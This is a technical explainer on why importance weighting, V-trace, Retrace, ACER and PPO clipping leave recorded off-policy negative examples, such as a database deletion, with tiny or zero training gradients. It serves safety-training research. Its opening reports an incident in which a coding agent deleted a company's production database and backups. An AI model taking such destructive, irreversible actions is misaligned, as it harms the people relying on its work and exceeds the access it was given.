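# How importance ratios and PPO clipping silence off-policy negative examples

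## Training an agent on dangerous actions it did not take

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a program or a judge grades the result, and an optimizer adjusts the system's parameters to make actions with good grades more likely and actions with bad grades less likely. Developers apply reinforcement learning to large language models after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They now also apply it to agents, which are language models that can run code, edit files and call outside services.

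Developers sometimes want to train an agent away from a disastrous action that it almost never takes, using a record of another model or a human tester taking that action. The standard methods for learning from such records scale the penalty by how likely the agent is to take the action, relative to the source of the record. Because the agent almost never takes the action, the scaled penalty is close to zero, and PPO, a widely used training method, can reduce it to exactly zero. Removing the scaling restores the penalty, but the loss then has no lower bound.

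On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, adds that the outage lasted 30 hours and attributes the deletion to the agent misreading a routine task. The case shows that agents with live access can do this, but neither account gives a rate.

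### Policies, logits and the policy gradient

A policy is a probability distribution over what to do next. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of those token probabilities. A tool call is also a string of tokens, so the policy assigns a probability to "delete this volume" too. In this section, π is the current policy, the one being trained, and π(a) is the probability it gives to an action a.

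The network does not output probabilities directly. It outputs a score for each option, the logit z(a), and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all options b.

The policy depends only on the differences between logits, so raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change it. Raising just one logit lowers the probability of every other action.

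A raw reward is hard to interpret without knowing what the model usually gets, so training uses the advantage A, which is the reward minus a baseline. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the baseline is the average reward over a group of attempts at the same problem. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the group's rewards.) Suppose seven of eight attempts score 0 and the other deletes a database and scores −1. The mean is −0.125, so the deletion has an advantage of −0.875 and each of the other attempts has +0.125. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero, and Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* that the group then provides no training signal.

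The policy-gradient update then moves the parameters in the direction

A ∇log π(a),

where ∇log π(a) is the direction in which the log-probability of a rises fastest. A positive advantage moves the policy along it, a negative one against it. Averaged over actions that π itself produces, this direction is the gradient of the expected reward, which is the whole justification for using it.

For a softmax, the derivative of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to a's own logit and −π(b) with respect to the logit of any other option b. Punishing a therefore lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − π(a) and raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities. These derivatives stay bounded however unlikely a becomes. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Gaussian policies over continuous actions, where the gradient grows without limit.

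### Why on-policy training corrects itself, and what it never sees

Training is on-policy when the current policy produced the data, and off-policy otherwise. In on-policy training, the average push against a bad action shrinks as the action becomes rare. Suppose an action has advantage −1 and the alternatives have advantage zero. If the policy takes the action with probability 0.1, each occurrence pushes its logit down by 0.9, so the average push per attempt is 0.09. At a probability of 0.001, each occurrence pushes the logit down by nearly 1, but the action is so rare that the average push is about 0.001. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that plain policy gradient can cope with negative rewards on-policy because low-probability responses are unlikely to appear in the data.

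When training reuses a fixed record, the updates no longer weaken as the action becomes less likely. Huo and colleagues prove that each time a trainer applies the same negative example, the action's probability falls and the next gradient is at least as large as the last. For a softmax, the gradient on the action's logit has size 1 − π(a), which approaches 1 as the probability π(a) approaches 0.

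The brake also has a drawback, which researchers noticed well before language-model agents existed. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) studied deep Q-networks, which learn an estimated value for each action and keep recent experience in a buffer. Once an agent avoided a catastrophe well enough that examples of it dropped out of the buffer, nothing in the data discouraged it any more, and the agent drifted back. On toy problems, the agents kept revisiting catastrophic states for as long as they kept learning. These were small value-learning systems from a decade ago, but the drift came from missing data, so the mechanism carries over to language models trained on-policy. If such a model drifts back towards a bad action, it is punished again only after it repeats the action.

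If an agent takes an action with probability one in a million, the action appears on average once in a million attempts. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents for safety, on-policy, with 2,353 tasks, eight attempts at each, and three passes over the tasks, or 56,472 attempts in total. If every attempt gave the agent a chance to delete a database, and it did so with probability one in a million, the chance of seeing even one deletion would be about 5.5%. Most tasks never give the agent that chance. If ten did, the run would contain 240 relevant attempts, and the chance of seeing a deletion would fall to about one in 4,000. Even if the probability of deletion rose a hundredfold, those 240 attempts would most likely include no deletions.

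A single sample might have little effect anyway. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small models on text puzzles in which the right move was sometimes rare, with 102,400 attempts per run, and counted how many groups had to contain a success before the model picked up the move. After about 35 such groups, the model had an even chance of having learned it. If an action occurs once in a million attempts, collecting 35 such groups would take roughly 35 million attempts. Their count is for rewarded actions in models of at most 85 million parameters, so it is only weak evidence of how many punishments a large agent would need.

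Agents act far more often in deployment than in training. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) observes that with perhaps a billion users running agents, a failure with a probability of one in a billion can still happen many times. If an agent deletes a database once in a million opportunities and gets a million opportunities a day, it will delete about one a day, even though it probably never deleted one during training.

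A reasonable objection is that learning generalizes. The logits are outputs of a shared network, so an update in one situation moves them in others. In one of the puzzle runs of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the right tool on a particular obstacle, yet the probability of that tool rose by 93 percentage points because the model had learned "switch after the default fails" elsewhere. Punishing careless actions that an agent takes often may well suppress a catastrophic one that it takes rarely. Consistent with this, Loye and colleagues found that most of their comparison models deleted files when given a vague request to clear unnecessary ones, while the model from their on-policy training asked for confirmation first. But the failures in that work were common ones. The average risk score of their smallest model fell from 52.7% to 15.9% on benchmarks with a few thousand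 cases in total, which is too few to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in ten thousand. A developer who worries about very rare actions therefore has reason to want the dangerous action itself in the training data.

### Stale data and foreign data

Recorded dangerous actions come from incident logs, other models with weaker safeguards, red teams (testers who try to provoke failures), and harmless trajectories edited to include a harmful step. A developer can also generate them by using the method of Yang and colleagues, who perturb a model's weights until the altered copy produces a chosen rare event far more often than the original.

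μ denotes the behavior policy, the distribution that produced the data. An off-policy negative example is an action with negative advantage that came from μ instead of π. How far μ lies from π matters a great deal, but the term "off-policy" covers both small and large gaps. Stale data come from an older copy of the same model, while foreign data come from any other source. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between samples reused from earlier rounds of training and a fixed dataset whose external sources may be unknown.

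Ordinary training methods produce stale data. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual practice of generating one large batch of responses, splitting it into pieces, and making one update per piece. With 8,192 responses in pieces of 1,024, the last update uses data from the model as it was seven updates earlier. Data also become stale when old samples are replayed or a newer model finishes half-written responses, and *BAPO* (2025) tests both. In all of these cases, π and μ began as the same distribution, and their probabilities remain close for most tokens.

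Nearly all published experiments on off-policy corrections for language models use data of this kind, mostly from mathematics. Le Roux and colleagues drew their main training data from the model's own earlier attempts at school and competition problems. In one experiment, they instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check solutions, using material generated by a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

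Most work that trains on data from another model uses it as examples to imitate. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods that mix in demonstrations from stronger models. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) adds attempts by a fixed external policy to the training groups of diffusion language models, where scoring both sources against one common mean could destabilize training. The closest evidence on using another model's responses as examples to avoid comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. *CroCo* (2026) tuned a multilingual model, EuroLLM-9B, on pairs written by a different model. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas pairs from EuroLLM-9B itself had improved them in 10 of 14 settings.

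The agent-safety work of Loye and colleagues may contain a second instance. They describe the pairs for their DPO comparison as samples from Qwen3-8B. If they used the same pairs for their two other models, those models were trained on another model's outputs. Both of those runs degenerated, leaving almost no working tool calls. Other training methods also collapsed on one of the two models, so the origin of the data is only one possible cause. None of these experiments tested penalizing a recorded catastrophe that the learner itself produces once in a million attempts, so applying their findings about stale mathematics answers to an action like deleting a database is a large extrapolation.

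### The importance ratio

The policy gradient is an average over actions from π. With records from μ in hand, one would like to compute that same average anyway. For any quantity f(a), three lines suffice:

average of f under π = Σ π(a) f(a)

= Σ μ(a) × [π(a) / μ(a)] × f(a)

= average of ρ(a) f(a) under μ, where ρ(a) = π(a) / μ(a).

The factor ρ, called the importance ratio, gives less weight to actions that μ takes more often than π would, and more weight to those it takes less often. This reweighting works as long as μ gives some probability to every action that contributes to the average. Replacing f with A ∇log π(a) gives the off-policy form of the policy gradient, ρ(a) A ∇log π(a). Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) note in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that replacing π with μ in the average, without adding ρ, no longer gives the gradient of the expected reward.

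The ratio for a sequence of tokens is the product of the per-token ratios, so modest differences between two models on each token can compound into a huge difference over a complete action. If a tool call has 20 tokens and π gives each one half the probability that μ does, the ratio for the whole call is 0.5^20, or just under one in a million.

### One decision, four actions

A single decision is enough to compare the training rules. An agent has to fix a fault in a database and has four options. The dangerous one, d, deletes the production database. The current policy chooses d with probability π(d) = 0.000001. A red team has recorded d from another model, which chooses it with probability μ(d) = 0.5. Deletion has a reward of −1 and the safe actions have a reward of 0. The average reward under π is therefore almost zero, and the advantage of d is A = −1 to within a millionth. The table gives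 the policy and the contribution of one record of d to each logit's update, calculated from A ∇log π(d), before any weighting or scaling by the learning rate.

| Action | Probability under π | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| d: delete the database | 0.000001 | −0.999999 |
| Ask the user for confirmation | about 0.7 | about +0.7 |
| Inspect the data without changing them | about 0.2 | about +0.2 |
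| Make a backup and stop | about 0.1 | about +0.1 |

The logit of d is already about 13.5 below that of the most likely action, since exp(13.5) is roughly 700,000. The record's importance ratio is 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. The developer therefore has a clear example of the worst thing the agent could do, and the uncorrected gradient against it is almost full size, but the correction factor is only two in a million. What gradient does each training rule give to d, and what should it give?

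## Importance weights and V-trace: what truncation does and does not change

Plain importance weighting multiplies the gradient on d by 0.000002. Recording d more often would not increase its expected gradient, because the ratio would shrink by the same factor.

### Recording d more often

Data from μ contain d with probability μ(d), so the contribution of d to the average update is

μ(d) × [π(d) / μ(d)] × A ∇log π(d) = π(d) A ∇log π(d).

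The behavior policy cancels out of the average. In the running example, half of the records contain d, each with a weight of 0.000002, so d contributes one in a million to the average weight over all records. If the red team's model deleted the database in 99% of its attempts, the weight of each record containing d would fall to about 0.00000101. If it did so in 1% of them, the weight would rise to 0.0001. In both cases d's contribution would still be one in a million, the same as in on-policy training.

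If a developer copied every record of d a hundred times but kept dividing by the old μ(d) of 0.5, the penalty on d would grow a hundredfold relative to everything else in the data. The weights would no longer be importance ratios, and the effect would be the same as multiplying the negative reward for a deletion by a hundred.

The red team's recordings do reduce noise. About 37% of on-policy runs of a million attempts would contain no deletion. With the recordings, half of the examples each contribute a tiny push, so the same total accumulates steadily. The standard deviation of the signal per example falls from about 0.001 to about 0.000001.

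The steady push is still very slow. Suppose the trainer adjusts the four logits directly, with a step size of 1, and applies the average update again and again. Each update lowers the logit of d by about π(d) and raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. Together, these changes lower log π(d) by

π(d) × (1 + Σ π(b)²), with the sum running over the safe actions b.

The bracket is close to 2 if one safe action has nearly all the probability, and close to 1 if many safe actions share it. So 1/π(d) grows by between 1 and 2 per update. π(d) halves when 1/π(d) rises from one million to two million, which takes between half a million and a million updates, or about 640,000 with the probabilities in the running example. The next halving takes roughly twice as many updates, because the weight has halved too. With a weight of 1, a single update would cut π(d) to about a fifth of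 its starting value. These figures assume a learning rate of 1. Real learning rates are far smaller, so all of these changes would take more updates.

### Large ratios and the effective sample size

Researchers who work on off-policy corrections have mostly worried about the opposite case, where the ratio is too large. The table shows both cases by filling in the rest of μ, on the assumption that the recorded model hardly ever inspects the data before acting.

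| Action | π | μ | Importance ratio | Ratio capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d: delete the database | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Ask the user for confirmation | about 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Inspect the data without changing them | about 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 | 1 |
| Make a backup and stop | about 0.1 | 0.099 | 1.01 | 1 |

About nine in ten batches of 100 records contain no inspection, so they represent an agent that never inspects anything, although the current policy inspects a fifth of the time. If a batch does contain an inspection, that record typically has about 72% of the total weight. If the grader misjudged it, the error would count 200 times.

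Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, write the variance of the ratio as

Σ μ(a) × (ρ(a) − 1)².

For the table this comes to about 40.3, of which inspection contributes 39.6 and the dangerous action 0.5. An action with a ratio below 1 can add at most μ(a), because (ρ − 1)² is then at most 1, but a large ratio can add any amount.

The effective sample size of a batch with weights w is (Σw)² / Σw². It is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be just as informative. When the weights are importance ratios, n records have an effective sample size of about n / (1 + variance), where the variance is that of the ratios. A thousand records from μ are therefore about as informative as 24 equally weighted ones.

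Truncating every ratio at 1 lowers the ratio for inspection from 200 to 1 and raises the effective sample size from 24 to about 500. Those 500 are the records of safe actions. The 500 records of d still have a weight of 0.000002 each, because a cap doesn't change ratios below it. Truncation also biases the average, because inspection now contributes 0.001 when it should contribute 0.2.

Lowering the cap doesn't give d a weight comparable to a safe record's either, unless the cap is so low that it removes the correction. With a cap of 0.001, a record of d still counts for a five-hundredth as much as a safe record. Below 0.000002, the cap binds on all four actions, so they all get the same weight. This is equivalent to training with no correction and a very small learning rate.

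### Products over tokens

So far d has been a single choice, but a real tool call has many tokens, and their ratios multiply. Twenty ratios of 0.5 multiply to just under one in a million, as in the earlier example, and twenty ratios of 2 multiply to just over a million. Over a response of 10,000 tokens, even ratios close to 1 have an extreme product, about 0.00005 if every ratio is 0.999 and about 22,000 if every ratio is 1.001.

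Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, derive the exact correction for a language model. The gradient term for token t must be multiplied by the product of all ratios from the first token up to and including t, because the old policy also chose the preceding text. Most training methods for language models use only the ratio for token t.

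The two choices lead to very different penalties for a recorded deletion. Suppose the other model writes a 20-token call with certainty, while the current policy gives each token a probability of 0.5 once the earlier ones are in place. The exact weight falls from 0.5 at the first token to about one in a million at the last. The exact advantage is close to zero at the first token, because the current policy would almost never go on to finish the call, and most negative at the last, which completes the deletion. Weight times advantage is about −0.0000005 for every token. A token-level method that gives all twenty tokens an advantage of −1 would instead penalize each of them substantially, with a weight of 0.5.

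The result changes if the two policies disagree about only one token, such as "delete". A token-level ratio then gives that token a weight of 0.000002 and the other nineteen a weight of 1. The tokens after "delete" still receive the full penalty, so the model becomes less likely to finish a deletion it has begun, but it learns almost nothing about beginning one. Whether a token-level method silences a recorded catastrophe therefore depends on where in the call the improbable tokens are. *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees* (Bamford and Ovalle, 2021) uses the same kind of weighting for game actions built from several parts, with one truncated ratio per part instead of a product.

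Lei and colleagues found that the exact product worked badly in practice. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with data that were 64 to 79 updates old, and compared several ways of using the ratios of earlier tokens. The exact product averaged 52.7 on seven benchmarks, and a token-level rule averaged 56.6. Their own method, MinPRO, which multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the tokens before it, averaged 58.3. They picked the best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks, so the smaller gaps should be read with some caution, but the product was clearly the worst of these three.

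MinPRO would not help with d. Lei and colleagues argue that tokens should have little influence when the current policy would rarely have written the text before them. If "delete" has a ratio of 0.000002, MinPRO applies that factor to every later token too, which removes the penalty that a token-level rule would have kept on those tokens. It also caps weights at 5 but sets no floor above zero. This approach may be sensible for slightly stale mathematics answers, but their experiments include no foreign data or rare disasters.

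Cao and colleagues show why the product is hard to avoid in theory. They consider updates that multiply a response's gradient by a weight and an advantage, and ask when such an update leaves the best policy unchanged. Without a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the weights at the best policy must be proportional to the full product of ratios. The variance of that product typically grows exponentially with the length of the response. If the best policy never deletes the database, the required weight on d at that policy is exactly zero.

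### How V-trace works

V-trace is the best-known use of truncated ratios. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for a system in which many machines played games while a central learner updated the policy. By the time a game reached the learner, the learner had usually updated the policy several times, so the data came from an older policy.

The method trains two things: the policy π, and a value function V(x), which estimates the total future reward from a situation x. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor γ just below 1 at each step. At step t the agent is in situation x(t), takes action a(t) and receives reward r(t). V-trace takes the importance ratio ρ(t) of that action and truncates it twice, with two caps W ≥ C:

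w(t) = min(W, ρ(t))

c(t) = min(C, ρ(t)).

The first weight multiplies the surprise at step t, which is the gap between what the value function predicted and what it predicts one step later, with the reward included:

δ(t) = w(t) × [r(t) + γ V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t))].

The second weight controls how far a surprise travels back to earlier steps. The target for the value at step s is

v(s) = V(x(s)) + δ(s) + γ c(s) δ(s+1) + γ² c(s) c(s+1) δ(s+2) + …

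and so on, up to a fixed number of steps. The running product of the c's is the trace. The same target also has a recursive form, which is easier to compute:

v(s) = V(x(s)) + δ(s) + γ c(s) × [v(s+1) − V(x(s+1))].

The learner then moves V(x(s)) towards v(s), and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

w(s) × [r(s) + γ v(s+1) − V(x(s))] × ∇log π(a(s)).

The term in square brackets is used as the advantage. Espeholt and colleagues also allow a bonus that rewards randomness, to prevent the policy from settling too early. If π and μ are the same and both caps are at least 1, every weight equals 1 and V-trace reduces to ordinary on-policy learning.

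The caps have different effects. C changes how fast the value function converges but has no effect on where it ends up. W determines the destination. For a finite W, the value function converges to the value of a policy somewhere between μ and π:

π_W(a) = min(W μ(a), π(a)) / Σ min(W μ(b), π(b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

With the numbers in the table and W = 1, this policy asks for confirmation with probability 0.8, makes a backup with probability 0.198, inspects the data with probability 0.002 and deletes the database with probability 0.000002. Truncation has made inspection a hundred times rarer than it is under π, while the probability of deletion has doubled from one in a million. The result is quite a good estimate of how dangerous the current policy is, but it makes very little use of the red team's records, since half of them show a deletion.

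### What a tiny ratio does to the steps before d

A near-zero ratio at d also keeps most of the penalty from reaching the steps that led to it. For example, in a recorded episode with three steps, the agent opens a file of credentials, deletes the database, and then writes a report saying that the job is done. The grader reads the report and gives a reward of −1. Assume that the two harmless-looking steps have a ratio of 1, both caps are 1, γ is 1, and the value function starts at zero everywhere.

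| Step | Capped ratio | Advantage in the policy update | Ratio × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the credentials file | 1 | −0.000002 | −0.000002 |
| d: delete the database | 0.000002 | −1 | −0.000002 |
| Write the report | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The penalty comes at the last step and is propagated back to the earlier ones. Deletion gets the full advantage of −1, because its update uses v(s+1), the target for the situation right after the deletion, but the weight w(s) shrinks that update to 0.000002. The update for opening the credentials file has full weight, but the penalty reaches it only through the trace at d, which reduces it to two millionths of its size. If the grader gave the −1 at the moment of deletion instead, the result for the first two steps would be the same, because w(t) would shrink the surprise at d by the same factor.

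Only the report gets the full penalty, and only temporarily. The value function soon learns that the situation after a deletion is worth −1, and the report then no longer looks worse than expected. Even then, the updates for the first two steps, the one that made the deletion possible and the deletion itself, stay tiny. So the learner can learn to predict accurately how bad a deletion is while its policy barely moves away from either step.

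This matters if a developer hoped to train against warning signs. A recorded catastrophe often includes earlier mistakes that the current policy makes often, such as looking for broader permissions than the task needs. Those steps could have ratios near 1 and receive strong updates, but V-trace assigns them none of the penalty for what follows, unless the grader also penalizes them directly.

Shortening the trace also makes the learner rely more on its own value estimates and less on observed rewards. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL* that truncating the ratios reduces variance in this way, but that relying too much on these estimates can make off-policy learning unstable.

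### What the IMPALA experiments tested

Espeholt and colleagues compared V-trace with three alternatives on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D games. The one-step method multiplied the policy update by the truncated ratio but left the value function uncorrected. The ε-correction added 0.000001 during the gradient calculation to keep log π from becoming extreme. The third method had no correction. They tested each method on fresh data alone and then with replay, which drew half of every batch from a store of older games. The table gives the average final score of the best three of 24 hyperparameter settings, first without replay and then with it.

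| Method | Water maze | Keys and doors | Laser tag | Goal finding | Fruit collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-trace | 46.8 → 47.1 | 32.9 → 35.8 | 31.3 → 34.5 | 229.2 → 250.8 | 43.8 → 46.9 |
| One-step | 51.8 → 54.7 | 35.9 → 34.4 | 25.4 → 26.4 | 215.8 → 204.8 | 43.7 → 41.6 |
| ε-correction | 44.2 → 30.4 | 27.3 → 30.2 | 4.3 → 3.9 | 107.7 → 101.5 | 41.5 → 37.6 |
| No correction | 40.3 → 35.0 | 29.1 → 21.1 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 94.9 → 85.0 | 16.1 → 11.2 |

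When replay made the data older, V-trace was the only method that improved on all five tasks, and training without a correction got worse on all five. Of the caps tested for w (1, 10 and 100), 1 worked best. This is good evidence that ignoring the difference between π and μ can hurt performance, even when μ is a recent copy of π. But the evidence is eight years old and comes from small game-playing networks. The experiments also measured the average score, which would hardly change because of a mistake that happens once in a million decisions. They therefore can't show whether V-trace unlearns such mistakes, and the formulas suggest that it barely does.

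If the constant in the ε-correction goes inside the logarithm, the gradient becomes π/(π + ε) times its usual size. At π(d) = 0.000001 that factor is one half, so d would keep half of a full-strength update, and the factor would shrink gradually as d became rarer. The ε-correction was not designed as a penalty for rare actions, and its scores in the table are mostly poor.

### Retrace and ACER

V-trace grew out of Retrace, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2016. Retrace learns Q(x, a), the value of taking action a in situation x. Its trace at each later step is λ min(1, ρ), where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Munos and colleagues compare this rule with three older ones, and applying all four to d shows how few options there are.

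| Rule | Trace at each step | At d, with λ = 1 | Guaranteed to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | ρ | 0.000002 | for any π and μ |
| Q(λ) | λ | 1 | only if π is close to μ |
| Tree backup | λπ(a) | 0.000001 | for any π and μ |
| Retrace | λ min(1, ρ) | 0.000002 | for any π and μ |

Only Q(λ) passes the penalty back to the steps before d, and it loses its convergence guarantee when the policies differ a lot. For estimating the value of a fixed policy, the guarantee requires λ to be below (1 − γ) / (γε), where ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in the situation where that sum is largest. The sum is about 1 for the four actions in the running example, so with γ = 0.99, λ could be no more than about 0.01, and at most about 1% of a later penalty would pass back through each step. Munos and colleagues prove convergence for any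 trace between zero and the importance ratio, which is 0.000002 at d.

Retrace has one advantage when learning from a recorded catastrophe. Its trace starts after the first action, so the estimate of Q(x, d) needs no ratio at d. The learner can therefore use the red team's records to make full-size updates toward the value of deletion, −1, however rarely the current policy would delete anything. An agent that picks actions by comparing their Q-values could use this estimate directly. Munos and colleagues tested such agents on 60 Atari games, where Retrace scored best on 30 and tree backup on 15. Language models usually learn a policy without estimating Q-values, and Cao and colleagues note that learning such an estimate adds substantial overhead.

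ACER combines a learned Q with a policy gradient, so it might seem to offer a way out. It also includes a correction for the bias that truncation causes. Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, split the importance-weighted average into two parts. For any quantity f(a) and any cap c,

average of ρ(a) f(a) under μ

= average of min(c, ρ(a)) f(a) under μ

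\+ average of max(0, 1 − c/ρ(a)) f(a) under π.

The first part uses the recorded actions with truncated weights. The second samples new actions from the current policy and uses the learned Q for their values, since no rewards were recorded for them. Inspection, for example, has a ratio of 200. With the cap of 10 used for Atari, the recorded part contributes 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 and the new part contributes 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. Together they give 0.2, the right answer, and no weight is larger than 10.

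For d, the second part is exactly zero, because the ratio of 0.000002 is below the cap and truncation removed nothing. Even if the formula allowed a correction there, it would sample actions from π, which produces d once in a million draws. So ACER may have an accurate estimate of how bad deletion is and still barely use it. The correction repairs the bias on actions that μ took too rarely relative to π, but μ took d far more often than π would.

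In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the correction made no difference for a simulated fish or two-legged walker, but it enabled a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions to stand up instead of only kneeling. They suggest that ratios vary more when actions have many dimensions. A tool call with many tokens is similar, so the large ratios that truncation removes could matter for language models too. However, large ratios occur only for actions that are more probable under the current policy than under the policy that sampled them.

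### Mixing records from both policies

A trainer can also prevent large ratios by changing the sampler. Suppose a fraction α of the data comes from the current policy and the rest from μ, and the trainer treats the whole set as a sample from the mixture

m(a) = α π(a) + (1 − α) μ(a).

Since m(a) is at least α π(a), the ratio π(a) / m(a) is at most 1/α. With half the data from each source, no weight is larger than 2. The weight on inspection falls from 200 to 1.99, and the effective sample size of a thousand records rises from 24 to about 720. The weights are not truncated, so they introduce no bias. However, the trainer needs both π(a) and μ(a) for every record, which is awkward if the dangerous examples came from a human tester or an edited log. Munos and colleagues suggest estimating μ from the data when it is unknown.

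For d, the ratio in an even mixture is 0.000001 / 0.2500005, or about 0.000004. The weight has doubled because d now appears half as often, so its average contribution is still one in a million. The mixture caps the ratio at 1/α but sets no positive lower bound. The ratio for d could approach that cap only if μ also almost never took d, which would leave hardly any recorded deletions to learn from.

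## What PPO's clip does to a negative example

Truncation leaves a recorded deletion with a tiny gradient. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the method from which GRPO takes its loss, usually removes even that. Schulman and colleagues introduced it in 2017 so that a trainer could make several updates on one batch without moving the policy far from the copy that generated the batch. For each recorded action, PPO maximizes

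min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. ε is usually 0.2, so the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

### The six cases

If the first of the two terms is smaller, the example gets the ordinary importance-weighted gradient, ρA∇log π(a), because the gradient of ρ is ρ∇log π(a). If the second term is smaller, it is a constant such as −0.8, so its gradient is zero. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) derives the result for every combination of advantage and ratio, and the table shows one example of each.

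| Advantage | Ratio | First term | Second term | Smaller term | Weight on A∇log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| +1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −1.2 | −2 | 2 |

PPO drops an example if its ratio has already moved more than 20% in the direction that the advantage favors. This makes sense for stale data, where each example starts with a ratio near 1. A ratio of 0.5 on a punished action then means training has already halved the action's probability, and the trainer can leave it alone until the next batch. A foreign record can have the same ratio even if training has never lowered the action's probability.

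For d, the first term is 0.000002 × −1 = −0.000002 and the second is 0.8 × −1 = −0.8. PPO takes the smaller, −0.8, so each record of d adds 0.8 to the loss. Small changes to the parameters don't affect this value, so the gradient is exactly zero.

When the advantage is negative, the unclipped term is the minimum only if the ratio is above the clipping range. Below the range, unclipped terms such as −0.000002 and −0.5 are larger than the clipped term, −0.8. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly states that the unclipped term is the minimum when the ratio is below 1 − ε, so the gradient survives and can correct an action whose probability has shrunk too much. Even a surviving gradient would not correct the shrinkage, because a negative advantage pushes the probability further down. A table in the same paper contradicts the text by giving PPO a weight of zero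 everywhere outside the range, which is correct for d.

The record of d produces no gradient until the ratio reaches 0.8, which happens when π(d) reaches 0.4, since μ(d) is 0.5. If a developer added these records as a safeguard in case the agent later drifts towards deleting databases, the records would not penalize deletion until the agent deleted the database in 40% of such situations. If the red team's model had deleted it only 1% of the time, the penalty would start at 0.8%, but there would be far fewer records of deletions.

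Removing the clip restores only the importance weight of 0.000002. Colletti and Holzinger show this another way, by proving that PPO's clip has the same gradient as a penalty for moving away from the old policy, with a separate strength for each example. The strength is zero where PPO keeps the gradient and −ρA where PPO removes it. For d it is 0.000002, just enough to cancel a push of the same size.

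The difference between a weight of 0.000002 and a weight of zero could matter only if every record in a run had a weight that small. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so it could scale the tiny steps back up unless the gradients fell below the small constant in its divisor, but it can't scale up a gradient of zero. In a normal batch, the safe examples have weights near 1 and determine the scale, so d has almost no effect with or without the clip.

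The argument for clipping is mostly about large ratios. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyze simplified versions of PPO that also penalize distance from a recent copy of the policy. They conclude that clipping limits the statistical error caused by large importance weights and doesn't directly improve optimization. A weight of 0.000002 doesn't cause this error, so this isn't a reason to clip it.

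### Dangerous actions that the agent already favors

PPO does not limit the ratio in the last row of the table, where the advantage is negative and the ratio is high. Suppose the current policy inspects the data with probability 0.2, and the recorded model did so with probability 0.001. In this record, inspecting the data locked the production database, so the grader gave it an advantage of −1. The ratio is 200, and PPO takes the smaller of −200 and −1.2, which is −200, so this record affects the update as much as 200 records with the same advantage and a ratio of 1.

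Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced dual-clip PPO while training an agent for the game Honor of Kings. When the advantage is negative, dual-clip PPO adds a floor to the objective:

max(min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A), cA), with c greater than 1.

With the common choice c = 3, the objective for the harmful inspection is max(−200, −3) = −3. This is again a constant, so the recording, which had 200 times the normal weight, now has none. The agent takes this harmful action in a fifth of its attempts, far more often than the model in the recording did, but training on the recording does not make the action less likely.

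Truncation, as in V-trace, would instead multiply the gradient by min(3, ρ), so the harmful inspection would keep a weight of 3. Dual-clip PPO also caps the ratio at 3, but it does so inside the objective, before the trainer takes the gradient, so the gradient for this example is zero.

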